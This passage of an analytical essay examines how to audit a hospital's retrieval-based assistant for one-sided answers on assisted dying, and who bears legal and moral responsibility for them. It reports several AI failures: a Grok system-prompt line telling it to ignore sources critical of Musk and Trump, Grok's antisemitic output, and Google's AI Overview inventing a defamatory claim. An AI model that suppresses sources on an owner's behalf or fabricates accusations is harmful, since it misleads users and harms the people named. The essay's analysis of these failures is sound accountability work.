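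ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, in which case ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 answers and Claude in 12. A gap of five answers could easily be due to chance, so the order of the chatbots is much less certain than the overall result. The prompts also involved the twelve sites, and if NewsGuard chose subjects that those sites had covered, ordinary election questions would lead chatbots to cite them less often.

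The lack of disclosure is the more important finding for an auditor, because a list of the sites' names would not have shown who was behind them. The Juneau Independent, an unconnected local newspaper, reported that American Independent Media was behind one of the sites, The Alaska Independent, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another, The Alaska Navigator. A useful inventory therefore records who owns and funds each source. In the hospital's corpus, this might reveal that a group campaigning on assisted dying had paid for a journal article.

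An auditor can't always find out who owns a source. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that target important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem it documented, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone with the answers could check its count of citations, but its analysts also decided which sites to call partisan, and a competitor might have chosen different ones.

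### Why a faithful answer can be one-sided

Developers often test RAG systems with a faithfulness score. In a common version, a second language model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages:

$$F=\frac{\text{number of claims that the passages support}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

This score can identify answers that go beyond their sources, as Google's reportedly did. But it compares the answer only with the retrieved passages, so it does not measure what those passages leave out.

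Suppose all five of the hospital's passages favour assisted dying, and the answer makes five claims, all supported by the passages. Its faithfulness score is 1. If the model adds from its training that assisted dying is wrong according to many doctors and religious traditions, the passages don't support this sixth claim, and the score falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. A vendor who adjusted the system to raise its faithfulness score would make it more likely to omit that claim.

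An auditor could detect a one-sided ranking by comparing the retrieved passages with the whole corpus, for example with the Wasserstein distance. Checking relevance would miss the problem, since five essays in favour of assisted dying are all relevant to a question about it. If the corpus contained no opposing texts, however, one-sided passages would match it and the comparison would show nothing wrong. To find that gap, the auditor needs to compare the corpus's inventory with an outside source, such as the reading lists of several universities and seminaries.

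### Removing and reordering passages

Another kind of test shows which passage changed a particular answer. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, present a tool that removes passages and asks the same question again. If *L*(*q*, *D*) is the model's answer to question *q* with passages *D*, the tool looks for the smallest set of passages *R* whose removal changes the answer:

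$$\min_{R\subseteq D}|R|\quad\text{such that}\quad L(q,D\setminus R)\neq L(q,D)$$

The tool removes each passage alone, then each pair, then larger sets. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those that seem most relevant, judging by either the retriever's scores or the model's internal attention values. Five passages give only 31 sets to try, but 20 give more than a million, so the tool stops after a maximum number of trials. It can also start with no passages and search for the fewest that change the model's unaided answer to a chosen one.

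The tool can also keep every passage and change the order. It starts with the orders most like the original, as measured by Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of passages. If *A* pairs keep their order and *B* pairs are reversed,

$$\tau=\frac{A-B}{A+B}$$

Swapping the first two of five passages reverses one pair out of ten, so *τ* = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Rorseth and colleagues demonstrate both tests by asking whether Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer or Rafael Nadal is the best tennis player, a question with no agreed answer. They gave a small Llama 2 model several documents that ranked the players by different measures, and it answered Federer. Every combination of documents that produced this answer included the one that ranked players by match wins. That document came first, and when the researchers moved it to second place, the answer changed to Djokovic. The document's position is no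 reason to prefer Federer, and a user who read the citations would not have suspected that the order mattered. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may be less sensitive to order, but an operator can easily check this.

The hospital would need to adapt the method. The tool detects a changed answer by comparing wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That works for short answers such as a player's name, but two long answers about assisted dying will almost always differ in wording, so the auditor would have to compare their stances. A model's answers may also vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to repeat the runs to tell whether removing a passage made the difference.

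Removing passages one at a time can also understate the influence of those that agree. If four passages make the same case for assisted dying, the answer may not change when any one is removed, because the other three remain. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The tool would then test pairs and larger sets. A swap test, which replaces the whole selection with passages from the other side, would give a quicker indication of whether the selection affects the answer.

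Both tests require the retrieved passages and a way to run the model with the operator's prompt. An outsider could paste the cited passages into the same model, but would be testing a slightly different system. Neither test shows the effect of a text that never reached the model.

### Why audits need repeating

The results of an audit can go out of date within weeks. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round frequently linked to the Ballot Brief, a site one person built with AI to influence what chatbots say about the election. In another study of election answers, Google's AI gave written summaries in the first round, but CyberScoop reports that before the second round it switched to giving only links for election queries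 in incognito mode.

A source can also stop changing without notice to its readers. Grokipedia is an encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Grok writes the articles and reviews readers' suggested corrections. By February 2026 it was also submitting most of the suggestions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April. They had noticed suggestions waiting for more than six weeks, although Grok had once decided many within minutes. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time, and that suggestion also went unreviewed.

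They then examined 34,519 articles with about 225,000 suggested edits between them. They found no decision from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting for one. To check whether Grok was changing articles without recording the changes, they compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April. None of the main text had changed.

The record of past decisions had changed, however. Grok seems to have rewritten the encyclopaedia on 14 March, and the site could no longer match many old suggestions to their passages and began to list accepted suggestions as rejected. For the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten suggestions that Grok had approved were now listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content. DiResta and Robertson could tell only because researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had saved the earlier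 log. An operator that wants others to trust its version history could regularly deposit a dated copy with someone else.

The lapse affected more than Grokipedia's own readers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. The companies behind those systems received no notice that Grokipedia had stopped accepting corrections.

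Grokipedia became active again in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions, and IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a redesigned home page and a page of live edits. An auditor who relied on the August findings would have been wrong by October. Errors remained after the restart. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. He also notes that Wikipedia reveals more than Grokipedia, including every change its editors make.

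The hospital could keep a fixed set of test questions and run it whenever the corpus, model, prompt or search software changes. It should also run the set on a schedule, because a vendor may change something without telling the hospital.

### What the rules require operators to disclose

Current rules in the United States and the European Union would give an auditor little of this. The closest American rule is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies that buy language models. It would cover a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital group.

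The memo requires agencies to ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency may also ask for items such as system prompts, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and features that make the model cite its sources. It may also ask about anything the vendor did that affects the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, which an agency could read as covering a corpus. But the memo doesn't mention an inventory of sources, ranking settings or logs of retrieved passages, and it doesn't require vendors to publish what they tell the agency.

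The memo's neutrality principle has an exception that could matter for a one-sided corpus. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could argue that a clear label naming the corpus meets the second condition. It is less clear whether a label is enough if it doesn't mention the excluded views.

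Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

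The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies to private companies. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they used for training. A patient in an EU hospital could therefore find out that the assistant is an AI system and roughly what the developer trained its model on. Neither duty requires the hospital to disclose which texts it chose for the model to search. The Act also requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but an assistant that only answers general questions about ethics would probably not be one.

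For now, disclosing its sources would be mostly voluntary for a private hospital. It could publish the inventory, the rules for inclusion and the system prompt without revealing patient information. Publishers may not let it share the full texts, but a list of titles, authors and funders would be enough for a critic to identify what is missing.

### Whose standard of balance the auditor uses

Even with complete records, an auditor could not determine from them which balance of sources is right. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. Someone who wants equal shares will see a bias to the left. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so someone who wants sources in proportion to what is available might see no bias. Someone who selects by quality might say that none of these sites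 belonged in the answers.

Auditors often build a particular standard of good sourcing into their scores. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. Many of the other failures presumably depend on what Forum AI considers biased or badly sourced, so a reader who disagrees with its criteria can't tell from the 90% figure how many answers they would have marked as failures.

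An audit that checks sources against a reference list also depends on the judgement of whoever made the list. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia with a copy of Wikipedia, which was possible because anyone can read both. It found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that the English Wikipedia community considers "generally unreliable" or has blacklisted. The result is clear, but it relies on Wikipedia's judgement of the sources, and Musk founded Grokipedia because he thought Wikipedia was too liberal.

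An auditor can partly address this by publishing the counts separately and comparing them against more than one standard. The hospital can help by stating its own standard before the audit, for example that each of the four positions on assisted dying should appear among the retrieved passages whenever a patient asks about it. The auditor could then check a few hundred answers and report how often they met that standard. A patient who thinks the four positions deserve unequal space would still disagree with the hospital, and more logs wouldn't settle that disagreement.

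## Who is responsible for the answer

Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient, as its own answer, that assisted dying is never permissible. The patient lives in a country that allows it for the terminally ill and had been thinking of applying. The patient then gives up the idea and dies a few weeks later in the way they had hoped to avoid. Their daughter finds the conversation and asks who is responsible for the answer. The hospital could blame the publisher's texts, the publisher could blame the search vendor's ranking, and the vendor could blame the laboratory's model.

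The daughter could mean at least four things by "responsible". A party is causally responsible if its actions helped produce the answer. It is to blame if it acted wrongly and knew, or should have known, better. It is answerable if it owes the people affected an explanation and defence of its decision, even if the decision was good. It is legally liable if a court can order it to pay compensation or to stop what it is doing.

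Someone is often responsible in one sense but not in another. A theologian whose essay shaped the answer helped to cause it, but did nothing wrong by publishing an argument. A hospital that chose its corpus with great care might not be to blame for the answer, but it should still be able to tell the daughter why it chose those texts. A manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if nobody was careless.

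### What each party controlled

Blame depends largely on what a party controlled and could foresee, and answerability on what it can explain. The table compares the parties in the hospital example.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a text | The argument in the text | That readers would meet the argument, though perhaps not as advice from a machine | The reasons for the argument |
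| Hospital group (operator) | The corpus, the system prompt and where the assistant runs | That patients would ask about assisted dying, and that one-sided texts would tilt the answers | Why it chose these texts and instructions |
| Search vendor | The ranking software and its default settings | That similarity scores can favour one side | How the ranking works, and the scores if it kept them |
| Laboratory (model developer) | The default stance, and how closely the model follows passages | That some operators would supply one-sided texts | Its rules and training aims, but not each sentence |
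| Patient (user) | The wording of the question and what to do with the answer | Very little, without knowing that a corpus exists | Why they trusted the answer |

The hospital is the most responsible. It chose these texts for these patients, and it could have tested the assistant with this question before launch.

An author's responsibility depends partly on when and for whom they wrote. Someone who published in a theology journal in 2010 could hardly have foreseen a bedside assistant, but someone who licensed an essay last year for use in medical software could. Neither decided that the patient would read one side without the other. The publisher came closer to deciding this if it sold the hospital a collection it described as balanced.

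A search vendor might argue, as Perplexity did over Truth Social, that it could not see or control the customer's sources. This is a reasonable excuse for not knowing about a particular text. But a company that sells a tool for restricting sources knows that customers will restrict them, and it could require customers to tell users about the restrictions as a condition of sale. The laboratory can't easily claim to be surprised either. At least one developer had thought about the problem, since OpenAI's 2025 rules listed selective omission as a way of steering users.

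The patient could have asked for the other side of the argument, but had no particular reason to think one was missing. Other users would bear more responsibility, such as a doctor who pasted the answer into a letter to the patient. The doctor would have the training to question it, and the patient would have more reason to rely on it.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in a 1980 article on public officials that so many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

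To see how it could arise at the hospital, suppose the assistant gives a flat verdict whenever the total lean against assisted dying exceeds 0.5, and the corpus, the ranking and the model each add 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The total is 0.6, so the patient gets the verdict. If any one of the three added nothing, the total would be 0.4 and the assistant would describe both sides. Each company can truthfully say that its own 0.2 was harmless by itself, yet each could have prevented the verdict.

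If the threshold is 0.3 instead, removing any one of the three companies still leaves a total of 0.4, so each can truthfully say that the patient would have read the same verdict without it. Under the usual test of causation, a company is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it, so none of the three counts as a cause.

Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, including what they could not have known. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, which in practice excuses each member. He did not think that an official escapes responsibility just because someone else would have done the same. On this view, the three companies can't use one another as an excuse, although none of them is responsible for the whole result.

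The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She added three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. A company can likewise call a bad answer a hallucination of the kind every model produces, blame "the AI", or refer the daughter to the terms of service. Nissenbaum also wanted to separate accountability from the duty to compensate, because a company can pay for a harm without explaining it.

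Many people can also shape an answer within a single organisation. In *Ground Truth Heterogeneity*, Alaie, Vallgren and Sandberg (2026) studied the development of a RAG chatbot for non-clinical use in a Swedish healthcare organisation that covers a whole county. They found that ground truth was difficult to establish at four levels: the organisation, its units, its teams and individual employees. This was mainly because different parts of the organisation handled knowledge differently, which made it harder to build a knowledge base that the chatbot could search reliably. Attempts to make answers more accurate also made them somewhat less relevant in context.

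If the right answer to a non-clinical question varies between teams, it will probably vary more on a moral question like assisted dying, which is usually much more contested. The hospital's board might adopt a neutral policy while the palliative care unit supplies its own leaflets, a team decides which version is current, and one employee uploads the files. That employee's choice of files could then determine what the assistant tells patients, although nobody decided that it should. Saying that the hospital chose the corpus may be legally correct but still hide the fact that no single person considered the corpus as a whole.

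### Whether anyone is responsible at all

Andreas Matthias went further than Thompson in a 2004 paper. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. Matthias argued that when a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its manufacturer and operator can no longer predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He called this a responsibility gap, and thought that society would have to either live with it or give up such machines. He considered giving them up unrealistic.

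Deborah Johnson (2015) replies that the gap is a choice, because whether anyone is responsible for an autonomous machine depends on the arrangements people make when they design and adopt it. She argues that they could refuse to accept a machine that nobody is responsible for. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that the gap exists. He argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover machines, because they include demanding an explanation and expecting better in future as well as assigning blame.

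Responsibility depends largely on how precisely a party must be able to predict the outcome. Anyone at the hospital could have predicted that a corpus of texts opposing assisted dying, with an instruction to answer only from them, would produce answers against it, even though nobody there could have predicted the exact sentence the patient read. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites can't tell which visitor it will bite next, but we don't normally accept that as an excuse.

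Matthias's argument is stronger if the system does something strange despite careful testing. Suppose the hospital balanced its texts and checked several hundred answers, but the model then combined two essays into a claim that neither author had made. It might be unfair to blame anyone for that. The hospital could still find the passages, explain what it had tested, and correct the system, so it could be answerable for the claim even if no one was to blame.

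### The employee xAI blamed

A different failure occurs when blame falls on someone who had only limited control. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice for taking over from it.

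xAI's handling of a biased instruction in February 2025 partly fits this description. Users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which was open for them to read, included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He attributed the line to an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. In another post he added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved.

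The employee had more control than Elish's pilots because the employee wrote the line, and deserves some blame if Babuschkin's account is accurate. But xAI had apparently let one person change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone else's approval, and that was a decision by the company's managers. The remark that the employee had not absorbed xAI's culture may explain the mistake, but it doesn't explain why nobody reviewed the change.

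Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, because xAI published its prompts, outsiders found the line and the company removed it quickly. Few operators with a one-sided corpus are that easy to catch. However, users did the checking he was praising, and they did it after the change had gone live.

The lack of review seems to have continued. In May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and said it would add checks so that nobody could change the prompts without review. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk to ask what those checks were and whether xAI had followed a different process for the May and July updates (US Senate, 2025). xAI can't answer these questions about its procedures by blaming an individual.

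At the hospital, the nearest person would probably be a doctor or nurse. If the assistant ends each answer by advising the patient to discuss it with the care team, the hospital could later say that the nurse should have corrected the answer. That would be unfair to a nurse who had never seen the conversation. The hospital could also blame the patient for not following the advice.

### Whether a citation shifts responsibility

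An operator might argue that an answer with a citation is the source's answer, and the argument has some basis in ordinary life. If you tell a friend that a train leaves at six "according to the timetable" and it doesn't, the friend will mostly blame the timetable. Philosophers of testimony sometimes call this passing the buck, because a speaker who relies on someone else's word can refer challenges to that person. A citation likewise lets the patient look up the theologian's essay and find reasons there that the assistant could only summarise.

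People usually reply that whoever selects a source is responsible for that choice. A theologian who writes an essay arguing that killing is always wrong can defend that claim, but not a hospital's decision to give patients only that essay. If a newspaper quoted only opponents of assisted dying, its readers would be right to complain to the editor, even if every quotation was accurate.

A hospital would have trouble avoiding responsibility for its assistant's answers by comparing the assistant to a library. Library readers can see the shelf and choose from it, whereas the assistant picks the passages and writes one answer. Nobody holds librarians responsible for the opinions in the books, but they are answerable for which books they select. A public library with 40 books against assisted dying and none in favour would have to justify that selection.

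Each party is responsible for its own decisions. The author is responsible for the argument, the operator for choosing that argument and leaving out others, and whoever built the system for the accuracy of the summary. A citation can shift only the responsibility for the argument, and only if the answer makes clear whose view it is. If a hospital's system displays "Assisted dying is never permissible", followed by a small numbered link, the sentence reads as the hospital's own claim.

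### False answers in court

In the first well-known ruling on a chatbot's advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused damage. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

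Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for a hospital to defend itself by pointing to its citations.

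German courts have considered the same defence in disputes about reputation. In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, included the claim that a Munich publishing house was known for dishonest business practices. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages did. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible in May. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's, because it had its own wording and structure and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

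Google argued that readers could follow the links and check. The court answered that speakers are normally still liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it through further research, and compared the overview to a front page that people read without opening the newspaper. It also noted that the publisher could not have sued the people who wrote the linked pages, since they had never made the accusation. This reason would be weaker if an answer had repeated its source faithfully. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not final and that Google said it would appeal.

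xAI had already lost a similar case. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction over a post by Grok's account on X about Campact, a German campaign group. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers' money financed the group.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of a search engine's AI answers. A perfume company had complained that the answers named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. It argued, among other things, that the operator decides which websites to index and base the answers on, which is close to the argument that whoever selects the sources is responsible for the selection. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected this argument, holding that the operator did not steer the content of the answers and only provided the technical means of presenting what other websites contained.

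The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because liability under European trademark law depends on whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, while liability under the law on reputation does not. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, nevertheless describes the courts' views of the operator's role as markedly different and the Berlin approach as arguably more realistic. Neither case involved an operator like the hospital, which picked every text itself instead of drawing on the open web as a search engine does. The hospital would therefore find it harder to argue that it merely provided the technology.

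### Defamation and Section 230 in the United States

American courts have so far mostly applied ordinary defamation law. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false embezzlement claim against him, and OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. The Munich court gave warnings and links much less weight.

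The activist Robby Starbuck has so far got further against Google. He alleges that its AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, cited sources that did not exist, and continued to produce falsehoods after he had complained repeatedly. On 24 July, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case, mainly because Delaware requires very little of a complaint at this stage. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, and left the new questions about AI for later. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, so his earlier complaints may matter.

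Google's three arguments for dismissal were about damages, publication and its state of mind. It did not rely on Section 230, the 1996 law which says an online service should not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Whether the law covers generated answers is disputed. It defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, and a company whose model writes a new sentence seems to fit that definition. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) contrasts services that relay other people's words, like carriers, with services that make editorial choices, like publishers, and treats Google's AI Overviews as a clearer case than social media feeds.

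RAG falls between repeating what others wrote and producing new content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can produce content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting what others wrote, and that Section 230 does not protect such content. The court decided the case without ruling on the point. A search vendor that returns a theologian's passage word for word is picking. A model that summarises the passage is arguably digesting it, and one that adds its own verdict goes further, though a single answer could do all three.

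Even where Section 230 applies, it has become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects the ruling to make lawsuits longer and costlier, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical. The ruling concerns users' posts, so it affects AI answers only if Section 230 covers those answers.

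### The EU's AI Act and its new product rules

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its work. The laboratory is the provider of the model. If the hospital group had the assistant built and runs it under its own name, it is probably both provider and deployer of the assistant. The patient is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use. The Act has no separate role for the people who wrote or chose the texts.

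The Act gives the daughter little to use in a lawsuit. In the publisher's case, the Munich court found that the provisions already in force only allowed a complaint to the market surveillance authority, apart from any remedies under national law. The Act's right to an explanation covers only decisions that a deployer makes about a person with the help of certain high-risk systems, and an answer to a moral question is not a decision about the patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

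A new Product Liability Directive will give more protection to people who suffer physical harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This would give an operator a strong reason to keep the audit records that a court might ask for.

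The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column in the newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

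It is unclear which side of that line an AI answer falls on. A company will say that the answer is information, and an injured person will say that software that produces dangerous answers is defective. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) describes a case in which an American judge drew a similar distinction in May 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI and Google after her son's death. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions within it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court tested the distinction at trial.

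### Why a slanted moral answer escapes these rules

The table applies these rules to five things the hospital's assistant might tell a patient. It is a rough guide because the law varies between countries.

| What the assistant tells the patient | Can someone prove it false? | Likely legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying is illegal here, when it is legal | Yes | Negligent misrepresentation |
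| A named doctor lost their licence for helping patients die, when this never happened | Yes | Defamation, by the doctor |
| Two drugs are safe together, when they are not | Yes | Negligence, or product liability if a court treats the answer as a defect |
| Assisted dying is never permissible | No | Probably none |
| Five accurate arguments against assisted dying, and none for it | No, each claim is accurate | Probably none, unless the omission itself counts as misleading |

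The daughter's case corresponds to the fourth row. Of the five elements in Moffatt's claim, she could probably show that the hospital owed its patient a duty of care. She could not show that the answer was untrue, because there is no accepted method for deciding that. She would have a better chance of showing that it was misleading, since a patient might take it to mean that no serious person disagrees. But courts are used to finding a statement misleading when it gives a wrong idea of a price or a policy, and a judge might hesitate to say how much of the opposing case a fair answer must include.

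Damage is even harder to prove. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, but the daughter would have to show that her parent would otherwise have chosen an assisted death and that missing it was a harm. Someone who believes assisted dying is wrong would say the answer spared the patient from a wrong. A court that awarded damages would therefore have to take a side on the question the hospital could not settle.

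German defamation law has the same limit. The Munich court repeated the established rule that opinions can't be true or false and that people may generally express even unfounded ones. It gave the overview's opinions less protection than a person's because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's conviction. It also found that the opinions rested on false facts. But the publisher could sue only because the overview was about the publisher. A statement like "Assisted dying is never permissible" doesn't put anyone's reputation at stake, because it names nobody.

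The Munich court expected Google, after a complaint, to compare the overview with the pages behind it. This would expose an invented accusation but not a slant, because an answer that faithfully repeats five one-sided texts would match its sources. Such an answer would also get a high faithfulness score.

There are good reasons not to extend the law much further. If courts could punish unbalanced moral answers, judges would have to decide what balance requires, and a government could use the same power against a Catholic hospital or a right-to-die society. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech would probably prevent courts from punishing such answers.

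### What answerability would add

The daughter might want an explanation rather than money. She might ask why the assistant gave that answer, who decided it should draw on those texts, and whether the next patient will read the same thing. The hospital can owe her this explanation even if it broke no law and does not agree that the answer was wrong.

Health services already have a model for explaining contested decisions. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" in the 1990s for decisions about which treatments to fund, where people disagree on principles and someone still has to choose. They set four conditions. The decision and its reasons must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised in light of new arguments. Some form of regulation must ensure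 that the other three conditions are met.

Applied to the corpus, the first condition would require the hospital to publish its list of texts and its reasons for choosing them. The second would allow the hospital to exclude an essay because its medical facts were out of date, but not because a donor disliked it. The third would let a disability group or a right-to-die society propose a missing text and receive a reasoned reply. The hospital could meet the fourth by giving its ethics committee, or an outside body, the power to order a review.

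Someone has to carry out each condition. The hospital could name a person to approve the corpus as a whole, since the division of work in the Swedish organisation suggests that otherwise nobody might do it. This person needs the authority to reject texts, delay a launch and switch the assistant off for a subject, so that they don't become a new crumple zone. If the board overrules them, it should give its reasons.

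A sceptic could reply that explanations are easy to give. xAI explained itself in February 2025 and again in May, and Grok still produced antisemitic posts in July. Explanations can also be rationalisations, especially if a company writes them after a complaint. Reasons the hospital recorded when it chose the texts would be more credible than reasons it came up with later. A regulator would not need to rule on assisted dying to fine an operator for failing to give reasons or keep records.

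The hospital can explain only what it knows, and that depends largely on its contracts. It could require the search vendor to keep the ranking scores, the laboratory to give notice of changes to the model, and the publisher to disclose who funded its texts. Without these terms, the person who meets the daughter could tell her which texts were in the corpus, but not why the model received those five.
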